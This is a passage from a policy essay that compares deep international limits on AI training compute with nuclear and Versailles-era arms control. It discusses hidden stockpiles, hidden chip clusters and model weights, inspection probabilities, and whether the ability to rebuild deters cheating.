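The comparison is weakest on reversal, because a frightened government could pause an AI buildup more easily than the powers of 1914 could pause their mobilizations. Engineers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so they can stop it for a week of talks and resume with little lost. They can also start with some of the chips and add more later, although not always efficiently, so a government is unlikely to face the all-or-nothing choice Russia faced. Chips on standby also don't become less ready over time, as tired troops do. The main losses from keeping them idle are money and whatever other work they could have been doing.

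Standing down would be harder to prove with AI than it would have been in 1914. Other states can see an army demobilize because the soldiers go home and the trains carry them back. A state that halts a training run still has the weights it has already produced, and it could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. Although a training run would be easy to stop, unlike the 1914 mobilizations, a rival might keep its own run going because it could not easily verify that the other state had stopped.

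The reward for going first is the hardest feature to judge. If two equally equipped states started training four days apart, the upper end of Van Evera's estimate for 1914, the first would have the finished model to itself for four days. Joffre could put the loss from a four-day delay at forty to forty-eight miles of French territory, but nobody can give a comparable figure for AI. A four-day lead might be worth close to nothing unless the model could do something decisive almost at once or speed up the building of its successor.

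That uncertainty is not very reassuring. The generals of 1914 had recent wars to learn from and still badly misjudged the value of attacking. Governments under a deep limit would have no war between AI powers to study, and officials who believed in a decisive lead would be as hard to refute as Foch was.

Training a model doesn't send troops across a border, so the fourth feature is absent unless governments add it. A military could add it by turning the last-resort attacks in the MIRI draft into a standing plan to strike as soon as a rival restarted. A restart would then mean war, much as mobilization did for Germany. The danger would be greater if the planners hadn't told the head of government, as with the German plan to seize Liège.

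An AI crisis would probably also be slower than the one in 1914. Ten days passed between Russia's first secret measures and the invasion of Belgium. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought this policy was right but came six or seven days too late. If rebuilding took a month, a leader in Grey's position would have several times that long to act. But if Trachtenberg is right that leaders bargained only because war had become a real prospect, they might let most of the month pass before they began to bargain.

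## Why hidden violations matter more as limits deepen

A government that had secretly broken a deep limit would enter a crisis with part of the rebuilding already done.

The value of that head start depends on how much everyone else may legally have. A hidden stock of a fixed size has a larger strategic effect as the permitted stock shrinks, and the largest effect when the permitted stock is zero. But if deeper limits also made violations harder to hide, the hidden stock would shrink too, and the danger might not grow.

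### Ten hidden warheads

Suppose two countries may each keep the same number of nuclear warheads, with every warhead at its own known site, and one country has hidden ten more. Suppose also that one warhead aimed at a single site has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it, and two have a 75 per cent chance. The table gives the average number of warheads the victim has left if the cheater fires all its warheads.

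| Permitted on each side | Hidden ten as a share of the permitted stock | Victim's survivors without cheating | Victim's survivors with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 500 | 497.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 50 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | no finite share | nobody is armed | only the cheater is armed |

In the first three rows, the ten hidden warheads reduce the victim's surviving arsenal by the same two and a half weapons, but the number left differs greatly. A country with 47 warheads left can do appalling damage in reply, much as it could with 497. With two or three it could still destroy a couple of cities, which might be enough to deter the attack. But the attacker now has about a 6 per cent chance of destroying all ten of the victim's permitted weapons, up from 0.1 per cent without the cheating. In the last row the victim has nothing to reply with, so lowering the limit from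 ten warheads to none changes the victim's position more than lowering it from 1,000 to ten.

In 1960, Kahn argued that the parties to an agreement could correct a violation only if its military effect was "small in percentage terms" compared with the existing balance. Ford, who quotes him, explains that this made Kahn wary of disarming too far. A country with a fairly large arsenal could cope with discovering a secret cache, whereas complete disarmament depended almost absolutely on nobody cheating. Kahn thought somebody would cheat, because each side would hide a few weapons in case the other had done the same.

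Percentages are only a rough guide. If the victim's ten permitted warheads were on submarines that nobody could find, the cheater could double its own force and still be unable to prevent retaliation. Ten warheads at known sites would be much less safe. Kahn's rule works best when the permitted weapons are vulnerable, and it gives no usable number when the limit is zero.

Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, describes this problem as the instability of small numbers. When both forces are small, a modest change on one side, such as a secret stock or a quick build-up, can greatly alter the other's ability to retaliate. Missile defence also matters more when forces are small. A defence that can stop 50 warheads hardly matters to a country with 497 surviving warheads, but it would stop everything that a country with 47 could launch. *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher,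 2017) reports an estimate by George Lewis that this problem would begin once the largest nuclear powers had fewer than 500 weapons each, unless governments limited the spread of missile defences.

Reppy and Kelleher also think that analysts pay too much attention to whether two forces balance on a given day. For a long transition, they want arrangements in which a disturbance sets off reactions that restore the balance. Hidden weapons are hard to counter this way when the limit is zero. A country with 1,000 warheads that discovers ten secret ones can protest, demand their destruction and perhaps keep ten more of its own while it waits. A country with none can't match even ten without rearming, which breaks the limit it was trying to protect.

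### How good inspection has to be

Seymour Melman, an American industrial engineer who studied disarmament inspection, held that perfect inspection was impossible and that an agreement could work without it. He applied this to the total elimination of a weapon as well as to partial cuts, though it is easier to accept for partial cuts.

American officials later adopted a standard of "effective verification" that explains why. Under this standard, named after the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and Secretary of State James Baker, inspectors must detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit, but they don't have to catch every violation. Baker added that they should be able to spot patterns of smaller violations. With 1,000 warheads on each side, inspectors could miss ten for years and still meet the main requirement. But in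 Ford's view, a violation becomes militarily significant almost immediately when one country has any nuclear weapons and the others have none.

The cheater may also choose when the others find out. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned that a sudden improvement in Soviet nuclear capabilities would be especially destabilizing if Moscow revealed it during a crisis. To threaten others with secret weapons, a government would have to reveal its violation. It would probably wait until the threat was worth more than its reputation for keeping agreements.

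Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, turned the problem around and asked how small a permitted force could safely be. His answer appeared in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of an American journal. Wiesner argued that the minimum depends on how many missiles the other side could hide. On the assumptions behind the table, the relationship is simple as long as the hidden stock is no larger than the permitted one:

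smallest safe force = 2 × survivors needed + ½ × warheads the rival could hide

A country that wanted 50 warheads to survive an attack would need 150 if its rival could hide 100. If better inspection cut the possible hidden stock to ten, it would need 105. Wiesner therefore proposed starting with a substantial force and modest inspection, then reducing the force as inspection proved reliable. His plan suited the politics of the time, since the Soviet Union feared inspection while weapons remained and the West feared secret weapons where inspection was weak.

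Wiesner gave an example in which each side kept 200 missiles in protected underground sites. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's 200 to ten. Since the attacker could legally have only 200, it would have to hide 800, which even a fairly relaxed inspection system should detect. He warned that such figures depend heavily on how accurate the missiles are. Missiles have become much more accurate since, so an attacker would now need to hide fewer.

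The nuclear material worried Wiesner more. He reported that physical methods of estimating a country's past production left an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large weapons, which would be 25 to 250 percent of a permitted force of 200. Limits on missiles and bombers would help, since a hidden warhead is less useful without a way to deliver it. Wiesner also hoped that further study and interviews with staff could narrow the range. But he wanted to keep a small nuclear force at least until governments had considerable confidence in the inspectors. According to Wiesner, the West had withdrawn its comprehensive disarmament proposals in 1955 because some American experts feared that nobody could solve the problem of the hidden stockpile.

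### Whether cheating is easier to find at zero

Wiesner also argued that the hidden stock might shrink as disarmament went further. Countries that had disarmed extensively would no longer need military secrecy, so inspectors could move about more freely. Governments could also forbid secret weapons research, and a laboratory that refused visitors would attract attention.

Legal weapons also make illegal ones easier to hide. A country with 1,000 permitted warheads has guarded stores, special convoys, maintenance workshops and trained crews, and it can use them for extra warheads. An inspector who finds a warhead there still has to show that the country has more than 1,000. In a country allowed none, a single warhead, or a credible photograph of one, proves a violation.

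A total ban would remove some political obstacles too. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a 1961 dispute between the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin. McCloy wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin welcomed strict control of disarmament but refused any control over the remaining armaments. Soviet officials tended to regard such control as espionage.

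Soviet officials had some reason to worry. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. SIPRI notes that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate target locations. A country that had given up all its nuclear weapons would have no arsenal for inspectors to map, but they might still learn where it could rebuild one.

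All this makes each piece of evidence more telling, but there would also be less to find. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors needn't find every hidden missile, only one or a few if there were many. If each hidden missile has the same independent chance *q* of discovery, the chance of finding at least one among *n* is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance (*q*) of finding each hidden missile, they have a 99 per cent chance of catching a country that has hidden 100 missiles, but only a 40 per cent chance if it has hidden ten. They are therefore much less likely to detect the small hidden force that would matter in a disarmed world than the larger one needed to upset a balance between large arsenals. To get back to 99 per cent for ten missiles, inspectors would need about a 40 per cent chance of finding each one, so disarmament would have to make each missile eight times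 as easy to find.

Discoveries aren't independent. Ten warheads in one vault may all escape notice, or a single guard may reveal all ten. In 1960 the Soviet side argued that nobody could build a very large clandestine force before others noticed and responded. That seems right, but for a handful of warheads made before the treaty, the argument that a limit of zero is easier to inspect depends heavily on people talking. This argument weakens the original claim but doesn't overturn it.

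### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state under a deep limit on AI hides 10,000 H100 chips. At the working speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

A hidden run hardly matters if rivals are running large clusters. A rival with a million H100s could do the same 10^26 FLOP in about three days, and could do 10^28 by the time the hidden run finished. If the violator also had a million legal chips, the hidden ones would raise its total by 1 per cent, which is little reason to risk sanctions. For the same reason, the 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A's auditors might miss is tolerable before the pause.

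If rivals have stopped training, the hidden cluster, which was only a 1 per cent addition in a race, does all the world's frontier training, and nobody overtakes its run. After 290 days the violator has a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the others have only the models they had when training stopped.

The advantage from a hidden run, though, depends heavily on the models rivals already have. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI, so a hidden run just over 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty without necessarily producing a better model than those everyone can legally use. Scher and colleagues list gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The hidden cluster would need about two weeks to repeat a run of that size. If the best model before the treaty had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cluster would need four years to do that much training.

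Existing models therefore partly serve the same purpose as Wiesner's permitted missiles, because they reduce the advantage a small violation can bring. An agreement that went further and required everyone to delete their best models would remove this protection. The same 10,000 chips would then be more dangerous, since the violator would only have to beat a weaker model.

Better algorithms would also reduce the cushion. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed ceiling to become more capable over time, perhaps much more. A hidden cluster is much more worrying when its owner also has hidden research. If a state secretly found a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute, the four years would fall to about five months.

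A cluster of this size is harder to hide than a few warheads. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would have cost over $300 million in 2025. At full power, the chips would draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Under the draft's 16-chip limit, inspectors wouldn't need to know what the cluster was computing, because its existence would be a violation. Without a limit on data centres, another 10,000 chips might not be worth anyone's attention.

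The argument that deeper limits make cheating easier to find is therefore stronger for large AI clusters than for warheads, which can sit in a vault without electricity. But a state violating a ban on frontier training could still hide behind a good deal of legal activity, as Germany did when it secretly rearmed under the Versailles Treaty. Data centres would still run permitted models, and an owner might disguise a training run as ordinary use, so the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first. A state might also split its 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, each of a legal size, though training across so many sites would be slow with ordinary methods.

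### Hidden models and hidden capacity to make them

A government can use hidden warheads as soon as it decides to, whereas a hidden reactor must first make the plutonium for new ones. Wiesner expected that a secret programme could make only a few bombs a year and thought this much less serious than the material a country already had. At three bombs a year, making ten would take more than three years, and inspectors could find the programme at any time while it was still small.

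A hidden AI cluster is like the reactor, because it can't produce a new frontier model on its first day. A file of weights is more like a hidden warhead. Suppose a company finished an unusually capable model a month before the treaty and never announced it, and its government kept a copy. The government wouldn't have to train anything. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so the government could run a copy on a cluster small enough to stay outside monitoring. Running thousands of copies would take many more chips and be harder to hide.

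To find such a model, inspectors would have to reconstruct past production, which was also Wiesner's problem with nuclear material. They could compare a company's electricity use and computing records with the models it declared, and interview its engineers. A large gap in the records would be suspicious, but the company might explain it as a failed run or an experiment that led nowhere.

The delay also affects when inspection is most useful. Inspectors have up to 290 days to find the hidden cluster before it finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP, so regular checks after signing are valuable. They have no such period for weights that already exist, and most of the useful evidence about those weights would come from around the time of signing, when records were intact and engineers still remembered what they had trained.

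## Germany's secret rearmament under the Versailles Treaty

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 and spent the next sixteen years evading its military terms. Allied inspectors worked in the country for seven of those years. Historians have compared the inspectors' findings with captured German army papers, so the case is an unusual chance to see how much of the cheating other governments noticed and what they did about it.

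### The limits and the inspectors

The treaty capped the German army at 100,000 men and the navy at 15,000. Germany could have no air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas, and it had to give up conscription and its general staff, the officers who planned its wars. German troops had to stay out of the Rhineland, the region next to France and Belgium.

The Allies also tried to limit Germany's latent capacity. The treaty required soldiers to enlist for twelve years and new officers to serve for twenty-five, and no more than 5 per cent of the army could leave early in any year (Wargaming Miscellany, *Chapter I. Effectives and Cadres of the German Army*, 2019). These rules made it hard to build a reserve by passing large numbers of men through the ranks. An army of 100,000 would release about 8,300 trained men a year if everyone served the full twelve years, compared with 100,000 a year under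 one-year service.

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control oversaw the army, naval and air limits. The articles in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* let inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. Germany had to supply documents and labour and pay for the inspections. The military commission alone cost it about 21.8 million gold marks.

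But the inspectors couldn't punish violations themselves. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, describe them as essentially auditors who had to ask higher Allied bodies for sanctions. The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, which Burns and Urquidi consider too few.

Allied inspectors also started late, because the treaty took effect nearly seven months after it was signed. By then, private armed groups had formed and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. The Allies never got reliable figures for the weapons Germany had held at the armistice, so they could count what they destroyed but had no good way to work out how much they had missed.

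General Francis Bingham, who ran the arms inspections, said that the machinery for making sporting and military rifles was practically the same. By 1924 his inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to operate, but he didn't rule out that Germany could turn them back to making weapons in a war.

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, a centre of German industry, because Germany had defaulted on reparations. Germany stopped cooperating with the inspectors, and their work almost stopped for nearly two years. When it resumed in September 1924, they made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found a revived general staff, illegal short-term recruits and surplus weapons. These findings were public by June 1925, when the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuters report on them.

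The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament in February 1926 that the military commission would leave once it had satisfactorily finished its task (Hansard, 1926). That December the Allies agreed to withdraw it on 31 January 1927, although Germany had still not met all the terms. In one remaining dispute, over new fortifications in the east, the Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. The Spectator (1927) remarked that the Allies had in effect agreed to trust the Germans, though visiting experts later confirmed the demolitions. The League of Nations then took over supervision but never carried out an inspection.

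### Keeping the ability to rearm, 1920–1932

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, trained his small force as a cadre, a core of leaders around whom Germany could later build a much larger army. Some writers claim that 40,000 of the 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers. The share in the 1914 army was about 6 per cent, and at that ratio 40,000 would be enough for an army of some 670,000. Burns and Urquidi treat the figure with caution, but they think the army gained far more strength from legal selective recruitment, discipline and good command than from anything it did in secret.

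The general staff survived as the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, with sections for operations, organization, statistics and training. The inspectors uncovered it in 1923–24. The Allies called it a violation, although the historian Harold Gordon argues that the office was legal and necessary. By the end of the decade, British intelligence had noticed that the defence ministry's telephone directory listed a section called "Generalstab" (general staff).

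Much of the forbidden work took place abroad. The army opened a flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union in 1924, and by 1933 about 120 fighter pilots had trained there. It later ran a tank school at Kama, near Kazan. A joint venture to make poison gas failed in 1925, after the Soviets complained that the Germans were withholding information. Seeckt wanted to hide the Soviet projects even from his own government, but leading ministers had at least a general idea of the army's secret work.

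In 1922 the arms manufacturer Krupp set up a company in the Netherlands and staffed it with its own submarine designers, with a subsidy from the German navy. A shipyard in Finland used drawings from the Netherlands to build 250-ton submarines, which became the prototypes for Germany's U-1 to U-24. Krupp also controlled the Swedish arms firm Bofors for ten years and did some of its artillery work there. German aircraft companies worked through branches in several countries. Burns and Urquidi think that private work abroad may have stayed within the letter of the treaty, even when the German armed forces helped pay for it.

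The German army and navy kept some equipment one step short of being a weapon. The army issued anti-tank guns with steel carriages, shields and sights but wooden barrels. A British military attaché reckoned that if the army had real barrels in store, every unit could have working guns within hours. In 1932 the navy ordered torpedo tubes for its new fast boats, then removed and stored them for quick refitting. An inspector would have trouble deciding whether such a boat was an illegal weapon or only part of a mobilization base.

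The army also had hidden weapons. In February 1927 its chief, Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet that it had about 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. But he estimated that its ammunition would last only one day of battle.

By 1931 Germany's secret rearmament had produced ten tanks and 70 military aircraft. The army still had about 100,000 men, roughly the same as ten years earlier, while France had over 350,000 in Europe alone and Poland over 250,000. German planners hoped to mobilize 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but the army's ordnance office thought this unrealistic because there weren't enough weapons. In March 1933 the army had enough ammunition to fight Poland for two weeks.

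Germany doesn't seem to have cheated faster after the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll studied the army's mobilization plans and found no significant acceleration. She suggests several reasons, including fear of sanctions, the risk of discovery by foreign intelligence, and many Germans' support for disarmament. Burns and Urquidi add that rearmament was expensive, especially after 1929. Inspection was therefore only one of several restraints on Germany, and most of the others depended on who governed the country.

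### The open build-up, 1933–1936

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Burns and Urquidi give two sets of estimates for the size of the army, by the historians Burkhart Mueller-Hillebrand and Georges Castellan:

| | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–32 | about 100,000 | 96,000 |
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Late 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
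| Late 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

In late 1933 Hitler ordered the army to carry out its old plan for 21 divisions. Even with a cadre and years of secret preparation, the army still needed about 18 months. It was short of weapons, equipment and trained staff officers, although Seeckt had worked hard to preserve the general staff.

Industry moved from prototypes to production. Krupp delivered five tanks in August 1933 and 100 more in 1934. Aircraft output rose from 30 a month in 1933 to 425 in 1936. The government hid part of the cost by paying arms makers with bills drawn on a shell company called Mefo. The central bank guaranteed the bills, but they didn't appear in the published budget.

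Hitler kept rearmament quiet until 1935 partly because he feared that France would seize the Saar if he broke the treaty too openly. The League of Nations had governed this coal region since the war, and it was to vote in January 1935 on whether to rejoin Germany. Germany got the Saar back on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that he had an air force, and a week later he brought back conscription and set a new target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. From then on he tended to exaggerate German strength instead of hiding it. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with him that made his new submarines legal. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, and France didn't stop them.

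### What Britain and France knew

In January 1930 the head of the British army, General George Milne, reported eight kinds of German violation, including the revived general staff, illegal reserves and arms manufacture through foreign firms. He thought the German army was not yet a threat but that its leaders were preparing for a large expansion once politics allowed. In October 1933 French officers estimated that the German army had about 140,000 men, which is between the two historians' figures for that time.

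In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked for comments. The Foreign Office still hadn't acknowledged it seven weeks later, when the French premier raised the matter in person. The War Office agreed with 90 per cent of the dossier, but the foreign secretary, John Simon, wrote that examining it "might...prove most embarrassing" during disarmament talks. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that taking the case to the League would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the idea. Three months later the Foreign Office admitted in a memo that it had been inclined to take the violations for granted.

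The French diplomat André Tardieu had predicted something like this in 1919. In a letter quoted in TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, he wrote that people who wanted peace would be inclined to reject disturbing inspection reports, that Germany would deny them, and that the governments would discuss them. British ministers did not want a violation confirmed because they would then have had to choose between punishing Germany, which might wreck the talks, and openly accepting that the treaty had failed. They could put off that choice as long as nobody officially examined the evidence.

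The Allies therefore failed mainly in how they responded to violations. Burns and Urquidi go further, concluding that the inspectors discovered every important violation of the 1920s. That is probably too generous, because the Allies at first knew nothing of the army's dealings with the Soviets, which became public only in 1926. Burns and Urquidi also concede that people who break treaties may not leave records of it. But gaps in Allied knowledge don't explain the failure to respond in 1933 and 1934, when both governments knew that Germany was rearming and roughly how fast.

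Better detection could still have made a response easier. Simon said that British evidence came from secret sources and couldn't serve as public proof. A permanent inspectorate might have supplied that proof even if it had told the British nothing new. The French also misread some of what they knew, and overestimating a violator can discourage action as much as missing the violation. Marshal Philippe Pétain told his government in February 1934 that Germany had 840,000 trained men, and many French estimates counted Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers. When German troops entered the Rhineland, French leaders didn't realize how much stronger their own army was.

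The Allies had also seen that a forceful response could backfire. The occupation of the Ruhr divided Britain from France and deprived the inspectors of access for nearly two years. More generally, David Kay, who led nuclear inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, argues in *With More at Stake, Less Will Be Verified* that inspections can fail against a determined regime even with sanctions and good intelligence behind them, and that military action may not reduce the regime's desire for the weapons.

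### How far the case applies to a mutual agreement

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) suggests asking, among other things, whether an arms control violator accepted the agreement willingly or under duress. Germany had no real choice but to accept the Versailles Treaty. The Allies also said that German disarmament would be a first step towards their own, but they didn't follow through. Many people in Britain came to think the limits were unfair, and so were reluctant to enforce them. A government that chose a deep limit on AI, and whose rivals accepted the same limit, would have less reason to cheat and a much weaker excuse for doing so.

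Versailles was also easier to enforce than a mutual agreement would be, because France had kept its army. France could safely tolerate German cheating for a decade, and it could have marched in 1934 without rearming first. If every party had disarmed, the same secret preparations would have been dangerous much sooner, because a hidden stock matters more when the permitted stock is smaller.

Only Germany had disarmed, so the case can't test whether mutual disarmament leads to a race. It does support Schelling's premise that the mobilization base would survive, since Germany kept one through seven years of visits by inspectors who had the right to go anywhere. Rearmament was still slow. Germany needed 18 months for 21 divisions, far longer than most crises last, and its neighbours had plenty of time to react. An AI agreement could rely on a slow response only if rebuilding AI also took a long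 time.

The parties to an AI agreement would also need a better way to decide how to respond to cheating. The Allies couldn't agree on what to do about Germany, even though Germany had no vote in the councils that judged it. Under the MIRI draft's unanimity rule, a joint response to cheating by the United States or China might need the cheater's approval. If the cheater refused, the other country would have to act alone, and if its leaders badly wanted the treaty to last, they might treat the evidence much as Simon treated the French dossier.

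## Whether the ability to rebuild deters cheating

When Germany rearmed in secret, its neighbours still had the kind of army it had given up. If every party to a treaty gives up the same weapon, none of them has it ready to use against a cheater, but each can threaten to rebuild it. Supporters of weaponless deterrence think this threat might be enough to deter cheating.

The idea that the ability to rebuild deters cheating is nearly as old as nuclear weapons. A 1946 American report proposed spreading nuclear plants among the great powers, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no lead. In 1960 Kahn, despite his doubts about disarmament, suggested that a mobilization base might be especially valuable under an arms control agreement. He later argued that a country able to react quickly could accept a treaty with known weaknesses, because it could keep a rival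 from gaining by breaking out. He thought Soviet leaders would readily believe the threat of a faster arms race.

Kahn was mostly thinking of treaties that left both sides armed. As Ford recounts, Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament activist, applied the idea to a world with no nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier plans for abolition had seemed to need a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. Schell saw an advantage in the fact that the knowledge of how to build the weapons would survive. If one country suddenly built an arsenal, the countries it threatened would build their own, restoring something like the Cold War balance. A government that foresaw this would have little reason to start. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". His treaty would let the main powers keep considerable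 preparations for making weapons, at an agreed level of readiness.

Mazarr's virtual arsenals would keep more hardware, since states would store the components of their weapons. A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force described a scenario in which the major powers would keep a few weapons and plan to rebuild hundreds more, or even one or two thousand, within months. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two American scientists, discussed the idea fairly favourably in 2010. They pointed out that governments had banned biological weapons even though many countries could make them. Ford doesn't find this very reassuring, because the biological weapons treaty has no inspection or enforcement system and some members have secretly kept weapons programmes.

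American governments already accept part of the argument. Since the 1990s they have kept undeployed warheads in case relations with other powers got worse, and the Obama administration expected that better factories would let it keep fewer of these spares. But the United States also had a large deployed force throughout, and it is much easier to trust a factory to replace a spare warhead than to replace the last one.

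Kahn's claim that breakout would be unprofitable can be written as a condition:

M + B < *p* × C

Here M is what a cheater can gain before anyone else rebuilds, and B is what the weapon is still worth to it once others have rebuilt. C is what the cheater loses by facing rearmed rivals, and *p* is the probability that they do rebuild. If M is 10, B is 5 and C is 30, a cheater should expect to lose overall as long as *p* is above 50 per cent. This slightly overstates the strength of deterrence, because it leaves out the extra gain to a cheater whose rivals never respond. The main objections to weaponless deterrence are that M or B is larger than its supporters think, or that *p* is smaller.

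### Capacity kept on purpose

Ford distinguishes two ways of having the ability to rebuild. In what he calls "Tier One", a government deliberately maintains the ability to deter others or protect itself against future threats. In "Tier Two", the ability is a by-product of a civilian nuclear industry.

The ability to build a bomb can be useful even when it is a by-product. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government about its alliance with the United States. Foreign Minister Taro Aso then said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons, because the alliance would work. Ford thinks Japan's obvious ability to build a bomb made Washington especially eager to reassure it.

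A treaty could forbid governments from keeping a team ready to rebuild, but it couldn't remove all the incidental capacity without closing much of the industry. George Perkovich and James Acton, who published a study of nuclear abolition in 2008, are among those who expect states to insist on some hedge against future threats. They also report that some disarmament activists dislike keeping such capacity deliberately, because it could undermine equality between countries that once had the bomb and those that never did.

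### Waltz's objection

Waltz thought Schell's phrase was wrong. "Only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence," he wrote, since a factory can't stop another factory from producing its goods. A cheater with real weapons would face rivals who had only the ability to build them, and it might hope that they would hesitate.

Governments might well hesitate to restart production. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, wondered what American president would do so without an extraordinary threat if it could instantly prompt many other countries to build weapons too. Michael Quinlan, formerly a senior British defence official, objected that weaponless deterrence requires "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" that nobody should count on.

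Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, replies that a world with many nuclear arsenals needs such wisdom even more, and that failures of wisdom would do less damage in a disarmed world. This is a reasonable defence of disarmament, but it doesn't show that a cheater would expect its rivals to rebuild. Sagan credits Glaser with a better argument for that. Some leaders today are relaxed about new nuclear states because they trust their own arsenals to deter those states. Without those arsenals, they would fear even a small violation more, and so be more likely to act. But fear can also make governments avoid the evidence, as Britain did with the French dossier in 1933.

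Waltz also doubted that a country could protect its allies by promising to rebuild its nuclear weapons. Even when the United States had many thousands of nuclear weapons, people questioned whether it would use them to defend its allies. Drell and Jeanloz, however, think states without the ability to rebuild could rely on an alliance with one that had it.

### Attacks that end before anyone rebuilds

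An aggressor could seize a city in a few days and then stop. Once the victim had rebuilt its nuclear weapons, its only remedy would be to threaten nuclear war over a city it had already lost, and the aggressor may not believe the threat. Cold War strategists called such a seizure the "Hamburg grab", and Waltz thought that virtual arsenals would make it more tempting. Some experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an attacker might time its campaign to end before the victim could rebuild. In the condition above, M would be large and the cheater would gain all of it before suffering any consequences.

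In *Influence Without Arms*, a study of countries that could build nuclear weapons but haven't, Fuhrmann (2024) largely concedes this point. A country worried about an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 would probably need to be within days of a bomb for its potential arsenal to help deter an attack.

Defenders of the idea answer that other forces could hold the aggressor back until the victim had rebuilt. Schell wanted large, openly tested missile defences, which would face only a small and untested secret force. But a cheater could have missile defences too, and these might stop the few missiles that its rivals rebuilt. Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, suggests keeping each country's defences much too small to stop the combined missile forces that the others could assemble. This would deter a cheater only if it believed that the others would cooperate.

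Conventional forces could also make an immediate response possible. The RAND paper describes such a response as conceivable against a country like North Korea, but very hard to imagine against China or Russia. A treaty between major powers would therefore depend heavily on the threat to rebuild.

### Whether the means of rebuilding would survive an attack

A cheater that could destroy its rivals' means of rebuilding could keep its monopoly indefinitely. Nearly everyone who has studied weaponless deterrence therefore insists that those means be able to survive an attack, including one with conventional weapons.

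Drell and Jeanloz think governments could manage this by spreading their facilities among deep tunnels. Ford replies that the whole process has to survive, which is harder than protecting the parts in separate caves. Schelling's worry about separated warheads and missiles applies even more to rebuilding, because it has more steps. If the missiles belong on submarines, an enemy could hit the assembly plant, the missile depot, the place where crews join warhead and missile, the loading dock, the port, the route out to sea or the communications used to coordinate the work.

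If there are seven steps and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all seven survive is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. With one equally protected backup for every step, it rises to about 93 per cent. Survival is therefore possible despite Ford's objection, but the backups make it expensive. Ford mentions one benefit of the expense, that only a few rich countries could afford a convincing system.

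Inspection makes the problem worse, because good inspectors learn where the facilities are and their reports would also help an attacker choose targets. Mazarr admits that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly", and he isn't sure anyone can resolve the conflict.

### States with other reasons to cheat

Weaponless deterrence assumes that countries want nuclear weapons mainly to deter other nuclear weapons. But a country that fears its neighbour's much larger army might prefer a world in which both have the bomb. For such a country, B is large. If B were 25 in the earlier example, M and B would total 35, more than C, so the country would gain by cheating even if its rivals were certain to rebuild.

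Ford says the literature has paid little attention to this problem. Dealing with the other motives separately may be difficult. O'Hanlon (2010), in *Thinking About Global Zero*, notes that Russia may feel a greater need for nuclear weapons than it did during the Cold War, because Western conventional forces are now superior. A promise by the West to rebuild its own bombs would not reduce that need.

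### The spread of readiness, and the people who maintain it

If the major powers kept teams ready to rebuild, other countries might do the same. Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst, called this danger "wildfire" proliferation. Each government would prepare a little more because the others had, and many countries that now have only incidental capacity would start to develop it deliberately.

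Ford answers that much of this spread will happen anyway as civilian industry develops, so deliberately keeping the capacity to rebuild may be the least bad choice for former nuclear powers. Fuhrmann is more positive, because he thinks the ability to build a bomb gives a threatened country some of the benefits of having one, and so a reason not to build one. Without those benefits, he would expect more countries to build weapons.

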